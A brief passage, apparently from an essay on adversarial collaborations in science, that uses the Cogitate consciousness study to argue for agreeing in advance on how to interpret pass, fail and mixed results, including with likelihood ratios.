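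They should also write down what each side will conclude from a pass, a failure or a mixed result, and name someone with no stake in the outcome to decide unclear cases. The Cogitate scientists did most of this but still had no rule for combining mixed results. Agreeing on likelihood ratios beforehand would have given them a rule, but they would have had to put a number on how strongly each failed prediction counted against their own theory.
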